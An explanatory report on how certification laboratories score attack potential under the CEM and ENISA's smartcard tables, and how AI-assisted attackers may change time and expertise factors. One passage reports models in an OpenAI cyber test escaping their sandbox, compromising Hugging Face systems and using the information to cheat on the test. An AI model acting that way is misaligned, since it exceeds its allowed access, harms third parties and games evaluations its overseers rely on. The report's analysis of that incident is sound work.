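# Rating attack potential for AI systems when attackers use AI

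## What attack potential measures and why AI matters to it

Attack potential is a score for the effort that an attack on a product requires. Laboratories that test the security of chips, payment cards and similar hardware rate the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attack takes, then add up the ratings. A higher score means a harder attack. The method is part of ISO/IEC 18045, which practitioners call the CEM, the evaluation methodology for Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Smartcard specialists have their own version, which goes back to at least July 2002, according to a version history from Common Criteria (2013). AI models could do little of an attacker's work then, but they can now do a good deal of it and have also become worth attacking.

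### Why certifiers measure effort

A bank card shows what the score is for. The chip on the card holds secret keys. When a customer pays, the shop's terminal sends the chip an unpredictable number, and the chip uses its keys to compute two codes in reply. The terminal checks one code on the spot and the issuing bank checks the other remotely, according to *EMV Security* (2025), a short guide from EMVCo, the technical body for chip payments. Anyone who extracted the keys could produce valid codes without the card.

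Given enough time, money and skill, an attacker can probably extract the secrets stored on a smartcard. The attacker can get hold of a card, keep it for weeks, measure the power it draws while it computes, or open the chip under a microscope. Because an attack is possible on both good and poor chips, certifiers ask how much work it takes. The stated aim of *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is to help express the "total effort required to mount a successful attack".

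How much effort an attack must require depends on what the keys give access to, and ENISA gives two cases. If a card holds only its own keys and the bank blocks them within days of the owner reporting the loss, an attacker who needs a week to extract them gains nothing. If the card holds keys shared by the whole payment system, blocking the lost card does not stop fraud with those keys, so an attack can succeed even if it takes a year. Where evaluators need a general limit beyond which an attack is impractical, ENISA suggests three to five years, roughly how long issuers use a generation of cards before replacing it.

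Under the CEM (available free as Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation*, 2022), a certified product may still have a known weakness if exploiting it takes more attack potential than the assumed attacker has. Common Criteria grades that attacker through a requirement called AVA_VAN, which has five levels. Levels 1 and 2 assume an attacker with "Basic" attack potential, and level 5 assumes one with "High". EMVCo's evaluations of payment products aim, where applicable, for the "High" level of the smartcard method, and EMVCo requires regular reviews before it extends a certificate.

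The score also leaves out how likely an attack is. The CEM describes attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, but the factors in its table cover only expertise and resources. It acknowledges that motivation can't be turned into a probability of attack except at the extremes, and that a target's value depends on who is valuing it. Someone who wants to know the risk to a product has to get the likelihood of an attack and the damage it would cause from other sources.

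### Who does what in a certification

Every evaluation has a target of evaluation, which is the product or part of a product being assessed. The certificate covers only that target. If the target is a bank card's chip and its software, for example, the certificate does not cover the bank's servers.

The developer makes the product and supplies the evidence the evaluation needs, such as design documents and, where necessary, source code. An evaluation laboratory tests the product. Its evaluators act as an attacker with the attack potential that the certificate assumes. They search for weaknesses, try to exploit them, and score any attack that works. A certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Many of these bodies belong to governments, including the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and the French agency ANSSI, both listed in Common Criteria's *Members of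 the CCRA*. The CCRA is an arrangement under which countries recognise one another's certificates. It had 36 participants by August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025).

The CEM separates these roles to prevent undue influence, and EU law requires a similar separation. The EU's certification scheme, the EUCC, is set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which forbids developers to certify themselves. A certification body may issue a certificate only after the laboratory's evaluation and its own review have both finished without objection. The certificate normally lasts at most five years, and the developer must commit to selling a product "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory examined.

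Attack potential scores can be disputed. In smartcard evaluations, the laboratory has to justify each value it assigns, and the developer can challenge the calculation. If they still disagree, the certification body makes the final decision, according to ENISA's document. A score is more reliable than one tester's opinion because several parties with different interests have reviewed it, but it is still a reasoned judgement rather than a measurement.

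### What an attacker may want from an AI system

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the leading models of OpenAI or Anthropic. Its weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developers use safeguards to stop a deployed model from helping with harmful tasks. These include training the model to refuse, classifiers (separate programs that screen inputs and outputs), monitoring, and account bans. A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block.

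An attacker may want to misuse the model or steal it. An attacker who wants to misuse it needs only an answer from the model, which stays on the developer's computers. They reach it through an ordinary customer account and have to get past its safeguards. An attacker who wants to steal the model needs its weights, which are protected like any valuable file, with network security, access rights, locked rooms and trustworthy staff. RAND, an American research organisation, has a scale for this kind of protection, with security levels from SL1 to SL5.

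The two bank cards in ENISA's document offer a rough comparison for misuse and weight theft. A developer who spots misuse can close the account and repair the safeguard, much as a bank blocks a lost card, so an attack that takes too long or attracts attention may fail. Stolen weights are closer to keys shared by a whole system. The thief can run the copy on other machines, beyond the developer's monitoring and bans, and no later repair can recover it. The comparison does not fit a published jailbreak, which may work from many accounts at once until the developer fixes it.

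The harm from either attack depends on what the model adds. Researchers call this uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other available tools. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an attacker on a ladder with some rungs already in place, such as money, training or a laboratory. A model supplies some of the missing rungs but not others. The same model can therefore help a trained expert a great deal and a novice without materials hardly at all, or the reverse.

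### AI as the thing attacked and AI as the attacker's tool

Discussions of "AI and attack potential" often mix two subjects that need different evidence. In the first, the AI system is the target of evaluation. An example is *ISO/IEC NP 25959*, a proposal concerning an attack potential table for image recognition, which the British standards body BSI put out for comment. It describes a driving system that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign because someone has stuck a carefully designed patch on it. The attacker might place the patch without using AI. The descriptions of the factors need adapting because, according to the proposal, they are too generic to apply to deep learning without modification or further guidance.

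In the other subject, AI is the attacker's tool, and the target can be anything, including a bank card with no AI in it. Anthropic has described a cyber espionage campaign that it disrupted in November 2025. The operators had an AI agent (a model that carries out many steps with software tools) run the attack. The operators used about as many techniques as attackers whom Anthropic rates as medium risk. Anthropic still gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100 because of how the agent linked the stages of the attack, which a count of the techniques an attacker knows would not measure.

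Defenders have the same AI tools as attackers. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reports in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* that it has built and tested its own AI system for penetration testing, which means attacking systems with permission to find their weaknesses. An evaluation laboratory could do the same, and AI would then change the tester's pace as well as the attacker's.

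Sometimes the two roles overlap. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS treats the case as dangerous capability occurring together with misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). The case also fits poorly with the usual definition of an AI-assisted attacker, a person or group that uses AI for part or all of an attack, because people had set the exercise but nobody had sent the models to Hugging Face.

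### What a rating is worth when attackers change

A score depends on assumptions about the attacker's speed and skill. If a laboratory finds that an attack takes an expert two months, the rating holds while experts are scarce and two months of their work is expensive. AI could change both conditions. In RAND's tests with human participants, both novices and technical users found the harder hacking exercises very difficult, even with eight hours and help from the leading chatbots of August 2025. According to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, people with no security background can now solve all of those exercises in under an hour if they can install Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs.

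That is a large change, but the exercises involved only software and were designed to have a solution. It does not show how quickly a novice with an agent could extract the keys from a certified chip, which may also require physical samples and laboratory equipment. A fall in one factor does not necessarily lower the overall score.

This kind of shift is not new to the method. The CEM already allows expertise or equipment to substitute for time, and it mentions freely shared tools that people with little expertise can use effectively. An AI agent looks like an extreme case of such a tool. However, the point values are, in the CEM's words, "not mathematically proven". The CEM permits adjusting them to the technology and the setting, and it directs evaluators to seek guidance from the evaluation authority. No formula converts a finding like RAND's into a new point value, so any revision will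 rest on agreement among practitioners, as the present values do.

Practitioners have started to discuss how AI is changing the calculation of attack potential. It was among the subjects of a panel, *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*, scheduled for the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) in Rome in autumn 2026. The abstract for a talk there, *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026), opens with the question of whether it still makes sense to certify products in the present way, and concludes that certification should evolve rather than be replaced. These conference announcements show little more than that the question is open among the people who run the system.

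Evidence on this question comes from four kinds of work. Certification documents specify how laboratories rate attacks. Uplift studies compare people with and without access to a model. Safeguard tests examine how hard it is to get forbidden help from a deployed model, and security frameworks describe what it takes to protect model weights from theft. These kinds of work have different purposes and measure different things, so results from one can rarely be converted into the terms of another.

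No published scheme yet combines them all, and the nearest efforts are unfinished. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, applies the smartcard ratings to software. For AI products, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG3 Liaison Statement to CCUF Nurnberg March 2026* (2026) reports that the image-recognition table was still a working draft that month. The working group was also studying whether the concept of a target of evaluation fits AI. A companion standard on evaluating AI functions, ISO/IEC 26160, is also under development, according to ISO. In ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), the table's project editor says the team is still drafting attack scenarios and is now considering language models and AI agents. The editor mentions a trial on a model product only as a possible later project.

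## How certification laboratories turn an attack into a score

A laboratory scores an attack once its evaluators have made it work, or have done enough of it to show that it would work. They describe the whole route from the untouched product to the stolen secret, pick a band for each factor, and add up the corresponding points. For smartcards certified under the EUCC, the points come from the second version of ENISA's smartcard document, dated February 2025. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) added that version to the scheme's rules. The second version applies to certifications started since 29 December 2025, and those already under way by then may use the earlier one.

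### Finding an attack and repeating it

The smartcard method divides every attack into an identification phase and an exploitation phase. Identification covers creating the attack, including building any equipment it needs, and showing for the first time that it succeeds. Exploitation covers repeating the attack on another copy of the product by following instructions. The CEM does not rate the two phases separately. According to ENISA, people who rely on smartcard certificates need to know how much effort it takes to demonstrate an attack and how much it takes to repeat it after, for example, someone has published a script on the internet.

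ENISA treats the identification phase as ending with a script, a step-by-step description of the attack, and assumes that a different attacker then receives it along with the background needed to use it. If the attack depends on disturbing the chip at one exact moment, the first attacker may have to reverse-engineer part of the chip to find that moment, while the second can read it in the script. The exploitation phase therefore often takes less time and skill. ENISA acknowledges in a footnote that full sharing is the worst case, since rival criminal groups may keep what they know to themselves.

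If the first attack uncovers a master key that every card shares, the exploitation phase scores no points, because the script can contain the key. The effort of inventing a new kind of attack counts towards identification only until a date that the certification body sets and the EUCC scheme harmonises. From then on, evaluators give no points for the invention, even when they use the attack on other products.

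Evaluators do not have to complete either phase. If an experiment reveals a few bits of a key, they must explain how an attacker would get the rest, perhaps by taking more measurements or trying every remaining possibility. They often estimate the exploitation phase instead of performing it, and give their reasons in the evaluation report. The final score is the sum of both phases. According to Common Criteria, an explicit statement of this rule was added to the document in December 2007.

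### Six factors and their points

These are the points in the ENISA table:

| Factor | Band | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under one hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under one day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under one week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under one month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over one month | 5 | 8 |
| | Over four months (by extrapolation only) | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | A layman | 0 | 0 |
| | A proficient attacker | 2 | 2 |
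| | An expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Multiple expert | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public information | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted information | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive information | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical information | 6 | 5 |
| | Critical+ information | 9 | Not practical |
| Access to the target | Under 10 samples | 0 | 0 |
| | Under 30 samples | 1 | 2 |
| | Under 100 samples | 2 | 4 |
| | Over 100 samples | 3 | 6 |
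| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| Open samples, or samples with known secrets | Public or not required | 0 | Does not apply |
| | Restricted | 2 | Does not apply |
| | Sensitive | 5 | Does not apply |
| | Critical | 9 | Does not apply |

Elapsed time is worth more points in exploitation than in identification in every band above an hour. Three weeks adds 3 points when spent finding the attack and 6 when spent repeating it. That weighting makes sense if repetition causes most of the harm, because an attack that takes three weeks per card will not support large-scale fraud, however quickly someone discovered it.

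Expertise ratings depend mainly on the ability to adapt. A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust settings as a manual describes. An expert can devise a new attack, rework a difficult one for a particular chip, or operate machines that take more than a manual to learn. "Multiple expert" applies only when the attack needs experts in strictly different fields, such as cryptography and hardware manipulation. If an attack needs several skills at different levels, only the highest level counts.

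Knowledge of the target measures how closely the developer guards the information the attack needs. Restricted information goes to other companies under a non-disclosure agreement. Sensitive information stays within particular teams, and critical information stays within teams that have a strict need to know it. Only a few individuals have Critical+ information, and outsiders can usually review it only on the developer's premises. This factor is normally zero in exploitation, because the script already contains what the first attacker learned.

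Access is scored by the number of samples an attacker needs. An attacker may need many because the attack destroys some, works only occasionally, or combines data from several. If the developer has declared the chip's packaging part of the protected product, removing the packaging can add up to 2 points in identification and 4 in exploitation. Equipment is rated mainly by purchase price. ENISA classes equipment costing up to €10,000 as standard, from there to €200,000 as specialised, and above that as bespoke.

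A laboratory may ask the developer for open samples, which ordinary attackers do not have. These are copies that run the evaluators' own test software without some of the usual protections, or copies whose secret key the evaluators already know. Because open samples save a great deal of time, evaluators calculate the score twice to keep them from distorting the result. The first calculation estimates the effort of an attacker who has no open samples. The second takes the effort the attack needed with the samples and adds points for how hard it would be to obtain them. The lower total normally counts. ENISA expects the two totals to be close and requires further analysis if they are not.

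As an exception, an attack that would be "not practical" without the special samples keeps that rating if the samples are not publicly available and the developer formally confirms that cards in use do not offer the function the evaluators relied on. Without this exception, a product could fail because of an attack that only a laboratory can perform.

### When the attacker has longer than the laboratory

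A laboratory spends much less time testing a product than a patient attacker could spend attacking it. ENISA estimates that testing a new chip from scratch at AVA_VAN.5, the most demanding level, takes about three person-months once the vulnerability analysis is complete. Testing software on an already certified chip takes one to three person-months. A laboratory may depart from these figures if it explains why to the certification body.

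At the end of testing, evaluators estimate how long the easiest complete attack would take someone outside the laboratory. The score uses this estimate, which may be longer or shorter than the time the evaluators spent themselves. The distinction was less clear in an earlier version of the table, which stopped at three months. Merle's *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards* lists the removal of that limit among the changes made by a working group of certifiers, laboratories and manufacturers.

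The row for more than four months covers cases where the laboratory stopped but the attacker would go on. Evaluators may use it only if they have measurements or analysis that let them calculate how the required time grows. Intuition is not enough, and neither is an attack that succeeded by luck. Compared with the row above, it adds only 1 point in identification and 2 in exploitation. If the developer disputes a well-founded extrapolation, the laboratory has to do extra testing. It must tell the certification body, and it may not take the hours from other planned attacks.

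A single "not practical" entry gives the attack a High rating whatever the other factors are. The CEM uses the term for an attack that no one could exploit in a timescale useful to an attacker. Evaluators decide this case by case because, as the two bank cards in ENISA's document showed, a week can be too long for one product while a year is short enough for another.

For samples, however, ENISA gives a formula. If the developer expects to build *n* products, identification becomes "not practical" at 2,000 samples or *n* / (1 + (log *n*)²), whichever is lower. For exploitation, the limit is the lower of 500 samples and *n* / (1 + (log *n*)³). With base-10 logarithms, a production run of 20,000 cards gives limits of 1,025 and 248 samples. For a run of a million cards, the formulas give results far above 2,000 and 500, so those fixed limits apply. The idea seems to be that nobody can quietly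 collect a large share of a small production run.

### From points to levels

Evaluators compare the score of every successful attack with the AVA_VAN level the developer has claimed. If any attack scores too low for that level, the product fails the vulnerability assessment, so its rating depends on the lowest-scoring successful attack the laboratory found.

The smartcard table and the CEM have different point ranges, and they also name the ranges differently. Matching them through the AVA_VAN levels gives this:

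| Smartcard total | Product resists attackers with this potential | CEM total | Potential an attacker needs | Highest AVA_VAN level still met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 16–20 | Basic | 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic | 14–19 | Moderate | 3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | 20–24 | High | 4 |
| 31 and above | High | 25 and above | Beyond High | 5 |

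The smartcard label refers to the strongest attacker the product withstands, while the CEM label refers to the weakest attacker who succeeds, which is always one step higher. "High" is therefore a pass at the top level in the smartcard table but a fail in the CEM table. Common Criteria gives the example of a developer who claims AVA_VAN.5 for a product that a 21-point attack defeats. The claim fails because the attack requires High potential, which means the product resists only attackers with Moderate potential.

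Smartcard developers are interested in the last two rows. The European Commission lists the smartcard document among those that support evaluations at AVA_VAN level 4 or 5, and a total of 24 or less meets neither level. iTeh Standards' *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), a draft European standard for tamper-resistant chips, also pairs level 4 with Moderate and level 5 with High.

### How the general table differs

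The smartcard ratings draw heavily on the CEM but use different tables and values, as GlobalPlatform points out. The general table in the CEM has a single column, so each value covers finding the attack and carrying it out:

| Factor | Bands and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to two weeks 2; up to a month 4; up to two months 7; up to three months 10; up to four months 13; up to five months 15; up to six months 17; longer 19 |
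| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none, which means nobody can exploit the attack |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

Window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access to the product, how many samples the attack uses up and how likely someone is to notice. The smartcard table replaces it with the number of samples, on the assumption that an attacker can buy cards and study them for as long as necessary.

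A short calculation in the CEM shows the general table in use. Users of a computer system choose a code of four to six digits, with no repeated digit and no run such as 7, 6, 5, 4. If a user picks only four digits, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possible codes, and removing the 14 runs leaves 5,026. The terminal allows 60 guesses an hour. An attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours. A layman with standard equipment and no knowledge of the system can therefore succeed within days, and the CEM gives the attack 1 point. (Its own table seems to give 2 points, one for a time of up to a week and one for easy access, but either total fails every level.)

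The tables differ most in how much of a score can come from time. In the CEM, an attack that takes more than six months gets 19 points for time alone, which is enough to meet AVA_VAN.3 and one point short of AVA_VAN.4. In the smartcard table, time can add at most 6 points in identification and 10 in exploitation. The total of 16 is the minimum for Basic, which corresponds to AVA_VAN.2.

The two tables differ even more when an attack gets faster. If the total time falls from six months to three weeks, the CEM score drops by 13 points, from 17 to 4, which is enough to take a product from AVA_VAN.5 to AVA_VAN.2. If the same saving occurs in the identification phase of a smartcard attack, the score drops by 3 points at most. A discovery that speeds up attackers could therefore sharply lower a product's rating under the CEM table without changing it under the smartcard table.

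### A worked example: extracting an AES key

Thiebeauld (2015), in *Walking through the attack rating methodology to manage the trust*, scored an attack on a secure element, a tamper-resistant chip. The chip holds a key for AES, a widely used encryption standard. The attacker recovers the complete key by statistical analysis, for example of how much power the chip draws while it encrypts. Thiebeauld, who headed the security company eShard, assigned these points:

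| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under one month: 3 | Under one day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the target | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Subtotal | 17 | 9 |

The total is 26, and all the values are the same in the 2025 table. This score is in the Moderate range. The certification in Thiebeauld's example requires 31, so this chip falls 5 points short of High.

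The two columns describe different attackers. Finding the attack takes an expert with critical design information up to a month. Someone with ordinary proficiency and no inside information can then repeat it in less than a day. Both need specialised equipment.

Small changes in the first column can change the rating. If identification took less than a week instead of less than a month, and required a proficient attacker instead of an expert, time would fall from 3 points to 2 and expertise from 5 to 2. The total would then be 22, which is Enhanced-Basic. This example illustrates the arithmetic, not how any certification body rates help from AI. It also doesn't show that AI would cause either change, and evaluators would first have to decide which factor an AI tool belongs under.

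The shorter time alone gives a total of 25, which is still Moderate, but the lower expertise alone gives 23, and the rating falls. This chip's rating depends more on the developer keeping its documents secret than on the attacker's time. Critical knowledge makes the largest single contribution to the total, at 6 points. If the design information became public and everything else stayed the same, the total would be 20, which is Basic.

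The choice of table can also change the result. Laboratories do not use the CEM table for smartcards, but the same attack can be scored on it for comparison. A total time of just under a month adds 4 points, an expert 6, critical knowledge 11 and specialised equipment 4. Access adds nothing if the attacker can buy chips freely. The total is 25, just enough for the chip to meet AVA_VAN.5, whereas the same attack makes it fail that level on the smartcard table. A time of under two weeks would lower the CEM total to 23, and the chip would fail there too. Still, the difference fits Merle's reasons for a separate smartcard table, which are that attack techniques in this field change very quickly and that powerful attacks are not necessarily costly.

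### What a sum of points leaves out

The point totals only put attacks in order and sort them into ranges. A total of 26 does not mean that an attack is twice as hard as one with a total of 13. Similarly, needing an expert and needing more than a month each earn 5 points in the identification column, but the table does not imply that an expert's skill is equivalent to a month of work.

The bands also mean that a large change can leave the score the same while a small one alters it. An identification phase that shrinks from 29 days to 8 still earns 3 points, but one that shrinks from 8 days to 6 loses a point, which can change the rating. The CEM reduces this problem by allowing intermediate values near a boundary. For example, an attack that uses twenty samples can earn anything between 1 and 4 points.

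The factors are also related, which simple addition does not account for. Under the CEM, expertise or equipment can substitute for time, so the same attack may have several valid descriptions with different totals. ENISA also expects the ratings for expertise and equipment to be broadly consistent, because expensive machines usually need experienced operators. An attack that needs such a machine therefore gets points twice for what is partly one obstacle. This may be reasonable, since expertise and equipment are both hard to obtain, but only as long as the two stay linked. If a machine became easy to operate without becoming cheaper, evaluators would have to rate them separately.

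Adding the phases together also hides how the points divide between them. In the AES example, the total of 26 fairly describes the whole job, from first idea to second stolen key, but once someone has published the script, only the 9 points of exploitation remain. Two attacks with the same total can therefore pose very different dangers after publication. The smartcard method at least records the split, so a bank that sees the full calculation can take it into account, but the CEM's single column doesn't record it.

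The CEM also warns that several vulnerabilities that each look hard to exploit may together justify a lower rating, since one may make another easier to exploit. The basic model does not account for luck either, but evaluators may cite an attack's reliance on an unlikely event as grounds for a different rating.

The most serious limit is that a laboratory can score only the attacks it thinks of. In *A Systematic Appraisal of Side Channel Evaluation Strategies*, Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues asked how well evaluations capture a product's true security. They include academics, engineers from the chip and card industry and an author from the French government. They accept that the rating system is meant to reduce subjectivity, but argue that the "best practical adversary" it aims at is hard to define, because what counts as practical is partly subjective and changes over time.

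Azouaoui and colleagues discuss a protected AES program published by the French agency ANSSI. Preliminary tests with up to 100,000 power measurements found no sign that the program leaked secret data. Other researchers then assumed a much better-informed attacker, who had the source code and could practise on a device whose internal random numbers were known. With measuring equipment worth a few thousand euros, that attacker needed fewer than 2,000 measurements to narrow the key down to a range a computer can search. Azouaoui and colleagues attribute this more than 50-fold difference in measurements mainly to the attacker's knowledge of the program and the practice with known random numbers.

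One proposal is for evaluators to begin with the strongest attacker they can specify, demonstrate an attack if possible, and then examine how much harder it becomes as they take away each advantage. Different laboratories would then have the same starting point, which they do not have when they search for a "practical" attacker. Somebody would still have to judge which advantages a real attacker would have. Smartcard evaluations already use a little of this approach in the double calculation for open samples.

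### How certifiers check the judgement

Evaluators still need judgement to use the table, so certifiers try to make them exercise it in similar ways and in front of others. They do this mainly through shared examples. ENISA's document describes types of attack that every smartcard evaluation must at least consider, from opening the chip to disturbing its random number generator. The descriptions are general, but certification bodies can supply more detailed ones, along with examples that show how to rate the attacks. Merle reports that the working group did extensive work on such examples to check the ratings of standard attacks and provide "landmarks". If most laboratories give a familiar attack about the same score, they can rate an unfamiliar one by comparison. A talk at the smartcard conference CARDIS (2012) described another safeguard, which is to test a laboratory's competence before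 it may do this work and to keep its knowledge current afterwards.

Outsiders cannot fully check the result because the detailed list of attack methods is confidential. Publishing it would also help attackers. Azouaoui and colleagues object that the list comes with no scientific grounds for including one attack and leaving out another. They doubt that such a list can represent the best available attacks, since the most effective one may be a combination that is not on it. They also note that the quality of power measurements depends on engineering skill, which is hard to assess. Two laboratories could try the same attack and get different results because one had a better measurement setup.

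The written rationale and the developer's right to challenge it address a different kind of error, since the developer can dispute a particular band rather than the total. In the AES example, the developer might argue to the certification body that the attack needs more than a month or that it needs experts in two fields. Each change would add 2 points.

This procedure is better at correcting scores that are too low than scores that are too high. A developer wants a high score, so it has little reason to contest one that overstates the attacker's difficulties. The laboratory and the certification body have to catch those errors without its help. No one in the process represents the cardholders or banks that would bear the loss, except to the extent that the certification body acts for them.

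Andrukiewicz and Krawiec (2025), in *The Proactive Face of Cybersecurity*, report that a Polish laboratory evaluating signature software against AVA_VAN.5 found no commonly recognised source of suitable attacks on software. The laboratory had to develop its own attacks and prove that they were demanding enough, using factor values from a framework for software products. One attack scored 29 points, where anything over 25 counts as very high. Critical knowledge accounted for 11 of those points, because the evaluators had studied the source code to find possible weaknesses. If an outside attacker could find the same weakness without the source code and with no more effort, the score would be 18. The laboratory had no shared catalogue of rated attacks to check such a judgement against, as a smartcard laboratory would have.

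## Attacker time when AI does part of the work

Elapsed time, the first factor in both rating tables, measures how long an attack takes. The CEM counts the time an attacker needs to notice that a weakness may exist, develop a way of using it and carry out the attack. The smartcard method separately counts the time to find an attack and the time to repeat it. Under both methods, a month of work counts as one month whether one person or fifty people work on the attack.

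The CEM's passcode example shows how elapsed time differs from effort. If a terminal accepts 60 guesses an hour, finding the passcode takes about 42 hours on average. An attacker who types every guess spends 42 person-hours. One who builds a small machine to type them might spend an afternoon on it and use almost no computing, but the elapsed time is still 42 hours. A cleverer machine would be no faster, because the terminal limits the rate of guesses.

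AI researchers also measure a model's time horizon, which is easy to confuse with these quantities. It is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes skilled people. The hours therefore measure the task's difficulty. A model with an eight-hour time horizon might finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes or two days, at a cost of a few dollars or a few thousand.

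### Many agents at once

Laboratories already shorten evaluations by adding evaluators. ENISA's estimate of three person-months for testing a new chip could mean one evaluator working for three months or three evaluators working for one month. Attackers can also finish sooner by adding people, and AI makes it easier to add capacity because a group with one working agent can start thirty copies without hiring or training anyone.

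Suppose an attacker has to search a large program for weaknesses, which would take one agent 300 hours, and then needs 20 hours to turn a weakness into an attack. The search divides well because agents can read different parts of the program. The last 20 hours do not divide if each step depends on the one before. With *n* agents, the calendar time is 20 + 300/*n* hours:

| Agents | Calendar time | Total work |
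|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 hours (about 13 days) | 320 agent-hours |
| 10 | 50 hours | 320 agent-hours |
| 30 | 30 hours | 320 agent-hours |
| 300 | 21 hours | 320 agent-hours |

The total work stays the same, and so does the computing bill if each agent costs the same per hour. In practice both would probably grow, since agents duplicate some of each other's work. Adding agents beyond a few dozen hardly helps. The cut from 13 days to 30 hours would lower a product's score by only one point on the CEM table, or by one point in the identification column of the smartcard table.

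Agents can also attack many targets at the same time. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, contrasts this with attacks that depend on human operators, whose skill and availability are limited. Simultaneous attacks multiply the damage without changing the elapsed time of each attack. The case for giving time more points in the exploitation phase assumes that the attacker has to attack cards one after another, so simultaneous attacks weaken it. If the target is software, an attacker with a thousand agents could finish a thousand three-week attacks in three weeks.

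### Steps that depend on the chip

Cards are harder to attack in bulk because someone has to handle them. Opening a chip's packaging, placing the chip under a probe and replacing it when it breaks all take time at a bench. An agent can plan this work and interpret the results, but it can't make a chemical or a chip work faster.

The time needed to collect measurements, for example, is the number of measurements multiplied by the time each one takes. The well-informed attacker on ANSSI's protected AES program needed fewer than 2,000 measurements, while earlier testers had found nothing with 100,000. At one measurement a second, 2,000 take about 33 minutes and 100,000 take about 28 hours. Better analysis can therefore shorten a physical step by making most of it unnecessary. However, that attacker relied on inside knowledge and practice, so the case does not show whether an AI model could shorten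 the step as much without them.

A second measuring bench may not save the attacker time, because if every card has its own key, all the measurements must come from the one card under attack. If many cards share a key, the attacker can measure several at once, but evaluators would then have to count the additional samples and equipment.

How much AI shortens an attack depends on how much of the attack's time goes to work that AI can speed up. Thiebeauld's AES example gives the identification phase as less than a month, without a breakdown. If three weeks of that were bench work and a few days were analysis, an agent that did the analysis instantly would still leave three weeks of work, which falls in the same time band. If most of it were analysis, the phase could shrink to less than a week. The main public measurements of AI attackers in 2026 use software tasks, so they help estimate how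 much AI speeds up the analysis, but not the bench work.

### How long a task models can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made the time horizon a common measure of AI progress. It gives people and models the same tasks, most of them in software, and rates each task by how long the people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

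METR also set tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Much of an attacker's work seems closer to tasks with checkable results. An agent can check whether a stolen key works, for example, so it can test its own guesses and carry on. Deciding which of several ideas deserves a month of bench time is more like the judgement tasks.

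The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures time horizons for cybersecurity at an 80% success rate. Its tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems, using at most 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text that the model reads and writes) per attempt. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. In February 2026 it estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, revising its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than expected from either trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

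Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied METR's method to offensive cybersecurity with the help of ten professionals. The Decoder reports its results, which are in the last row here:

| Study | Tasks | Success rate | Doubling time | Time horizon of leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues | Mostly software | 50% | 3.6 months | Up to 27 hours on new tasks |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 80% | 4.7 months, from late 2024 to February 2026 | Too long for the test to measure well |
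| Lyptus Research | Offensive cybersecurity | 50% | 5.7 months since 2024 | About 3 hours (Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex) |

Although these doubling times look similar, over a year they correspond to growth of about tenfold, sixfold and fourfold. The horizons themselves are not comparable, because the studies used different tasks, success rates and models.

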